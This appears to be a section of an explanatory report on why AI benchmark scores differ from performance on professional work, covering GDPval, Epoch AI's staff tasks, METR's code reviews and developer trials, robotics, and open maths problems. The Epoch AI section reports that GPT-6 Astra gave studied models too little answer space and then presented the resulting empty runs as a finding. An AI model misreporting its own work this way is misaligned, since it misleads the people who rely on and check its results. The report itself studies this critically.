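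Running GDPval properly takes about 2,000 hours of expert time for each model. Each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, taking over an hour per comparison. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, partly because they were also judging style and layout. They could sometimes guess which company's model had written a document, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

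Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a cheaper version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models with each other. Claude Fable 5 led it in June 2026 with a rating of 1,932. Because this version includes no human work, the rating can't show how often Fable 5 would beat a professional.

The tasks are also more clearly specified than most office work. The instructions contain everything the model needs to know about the assignment, whereas an employee often has to work out what the manager wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of this context, models did worse.

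### Why scores on "real work" differ so much

In February 2026 the best scores on three benchmarks of professional work ranged from 4% to 74%.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly design, video and audio | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing |
| Origin of tasks | Mostly past freelance jobs | Written by professionals | Written by professionals |
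| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Judge | People | AI with a checklist | People |
| Best score | 4% | 30% | 74% |

Each of these scores applies only to its own selection of tasks, so none of them measures the share of professional work that AI can do. Task length alone doesn't explain the differences, since the two-hour tasks had a lower success rate than the seven-hour ones. APEX-Agents hides the relevant files among unrelated documents, and its designers revised tasks to make them harder for AI models.

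Later tests were closer to messy office work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which requires models to complete multi-week projects using thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. The College Fix reported that no model, including Fable 5, completed any task in the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, a collection of more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations.

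As with tasks made up of many steps, a fairly capable system can look almost useless if it must get everything right. A system that meets each of ten independent requirements 80% of the time will meet all ten in only about 11% of projects. The 11% matters more to a client who wants to send the work off unread, but a client who plans to edit it would care more about the 80%.

### Epoch AI's own tasks

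Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In an earlier trial, its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his own job, and the AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the first results of a larger version, in which graders use the standards Epoch AI applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average.

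Hong and colleagues count a task that scored 65% as a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the same work from an employee. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little space for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a finding about those models. A reader who trusted the rest of the report could easily have believed it.

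*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on staff tasks, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the staff tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and have trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

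The 17-point gap might come from different strengths that cancel out in the general index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics index and 164 on the software index, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. But those two models had tied on the staff tasks in October, so this can't be the whole explanation. The new Claude model may also have improved at judgement and presentation, which few benchmarks measure.

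This trial is the closest of these tests to an ordinary job, but the job is at one small research organisation. The choice of tasks also lowers the scores, because staff removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing acceptable charts most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If all tasks had equal weight, adding a sixth kind with full marks would have raised the October average from 65% to about 71%. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore covers only the tasks that remained.

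Realistic tasks evidently don't settle which model is best either, since another November comparison produced a different ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and placed GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it was weak at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and criticised GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. Their choice is reasonable for a company deciding whether to pay for an expensive model, but it makes the test less representative of work in general.

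### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a more direct comparison because researchers can grade the same piece of work in two ways. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written solutions from five models and decide whether they would add each one to the project. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code.

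The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for human-written solutions, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Scores from the maintainers were 24 percentage points lower than scores from the automatic tests with this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

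The adjustment is based on only 47 human solutions, so the 68% has a standard error of about seven points, which METR left out of its margins of error. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would change the 50% in the example to between 42% and 62%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but only a much larger error would eliminate the gap.

Some of the rejected code didn't fix the problem or broke something else, and some was merely verbose or ignored the project's style. METR thinks better instructions could correct many of these faults. The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers can usually revise their code after a review. The human fixes in this sample averaged only about 17 lines, so the results may not apply to large changes.

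Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may fail other valid solutions. METR looked for this in a small sample and found it in only one of 27 problems.

The maintainers' reviews provide only weak evidence that real progress is slower than the test scores suggest. The reviewers' scores rose by about 10 points a year less than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the main improvement was in code quality, which the reviewers saw but the tests largely missed.

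### Timing developers with and without AI

Acceptable code can still take a long time to produce if someone has to keep correcting the AI. METR therefore ran a controlled trial between February and June 2025, in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), even though the best models at the time could fix roughly 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that the developers had believed AI was making them faster, so self-reported time savings are poor evidence.

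METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a larger trial that began in August 2025. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers both estimates unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no saving. METR adds that many developers now run several AI agents at once, so the time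 spent on one task is hard to define. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

A randomised trial is normally the best way to find out whether AI helps, since a benchmark can't show what happens when people use it. But trials become hard to run once people won't work without AI. Company records avoid that problem but require stronger assumptions. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before, but the maintainers' complaints about verbose code give some reason to doubt this. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and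 conclusion.

### Robots in simulation and at home

The 2026 AI Index reports that robots had an 89.4% success rate in simulation and a 12% success rate on real household tasks. In a simulated kitchen, a programmer decides which objects are present and how they behave. A real home may have a drawer that sticks, a glass that is hard to see, or a toy on the floor.

However, the 77-point difference does not measure the effect of leaving the simulator, because the two figures come from tests with different tasks. Running the same robot on the same tasks in both settings would separate the effect of the setting from the difficulty of the tasks. Still, the 12% is good evidence that a high simulation score does not mean a robot is ready to do housework. Simulations are common partly because physical trials are slow and can break things.

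### Open problems with no answer key

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed within a day. OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. November's results included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

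These results avoid several weaknesses of benchmarks. The models could not have memorised the solutions, because nobody had found them, and there was no answer key that could contain errors. Lean proofs are easy to check, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. The results show that the best AI systems can contribute new ideas at the highest level of a demanding field.

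They are much weaker evidence of how often AI succeeds. Calculating a success rate requires knowing the number of attempts, and companies announce successes more readily than failures. The problems also aren't a random sample of mathematics. A model can work on them without a laboratory, and it can test and discard ideas without affecting anyone.

When an AI model solves an open problem, the result is hard to place on a capability index. Item response theory estimates difficulty from the results of several models, but an open problem may provide one success and an unknown number of failures. Once a company publishes the solution, later models may learn it in training, so the problem is no longer a fair test. Counting solved problems wouldn't work well either, because it would give the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as a puzzle that few people had tried.

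Even how long a problem has been open is an unreliable guide to its difficulty. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the first. The obstacle had apparently been finding the idea, or believing that the hypothesis might be false.

In mathematics, rising benchmark scores were a fair sign that these discoveries were coming. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026, and that Fable 5 later scored 88%. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score leaves almost no room to measure further progress. A system that can prove a famous conjecture could now score nearly the same as one that can only solve difficult exercises.

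Success on open problems is also a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and its sister model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before release. But Fable 5.2 failed more than half of the freelance projects and fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. This unevenness matters more in practice than earlier models' trouble reading clocks, because employers pay for this work.

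### Two readings of the gap

One reading of this evidence is that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is. The maintainers' reviews support this most directly, because the same code scored much lower when people judged it. The 2025 slowdown also supports it, since developers lost time using models that could already fix many software problems on their own. Benchmark designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, but much paid work has neither. AI companies can also train models on tasks similar to those in the benchmarks.

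The other reading is that performance on real work lags behind benchmark scores but is catching up. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, and the share of GDPval comparisons that the best model won or tied rose from 47.6% to 74% in about five months. On Epoch AI's tasks, the top score rose from 65% to 82% in a month. For a client who accepts only finished work, years of partial improvement may bring almost no benefit until systems stop making the last few serious mistakes, when the benefit may rise rapidly.

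Both readings can be true, because one is about the level of ability and the other is about change. If useful performance were always half the benchmark score, a rise from 40% to 80% on the benchmark would mean a rise from 20% to 40% in practice. The benchmark would overstate ability throughout but correctly show that it had doubled. There is strong evidence that benchmarks overstate ability in software, but only weak evidence that they also exaggerate the rate of improvement.

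The view that AI is catching up on real work depends on tests that are starting to face the same pressures as other benchmarks. Anthropic included the Remote Labor Index in its launch announcement, so companies now have a reason to train models on similar freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private, which prevents companies from training on those projects but not on others like them. The index also leaves out work that involves clients or colleagues, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI can do such work. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores well on such tests to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time assigning them to AI and checking the results.

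Repeating METR's maintainer review with models from late 2026 would help show whether the gap is closing. The newest model in the original reviews was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released in September 2025, when the best automation rate on freelance projects was still below 3%.
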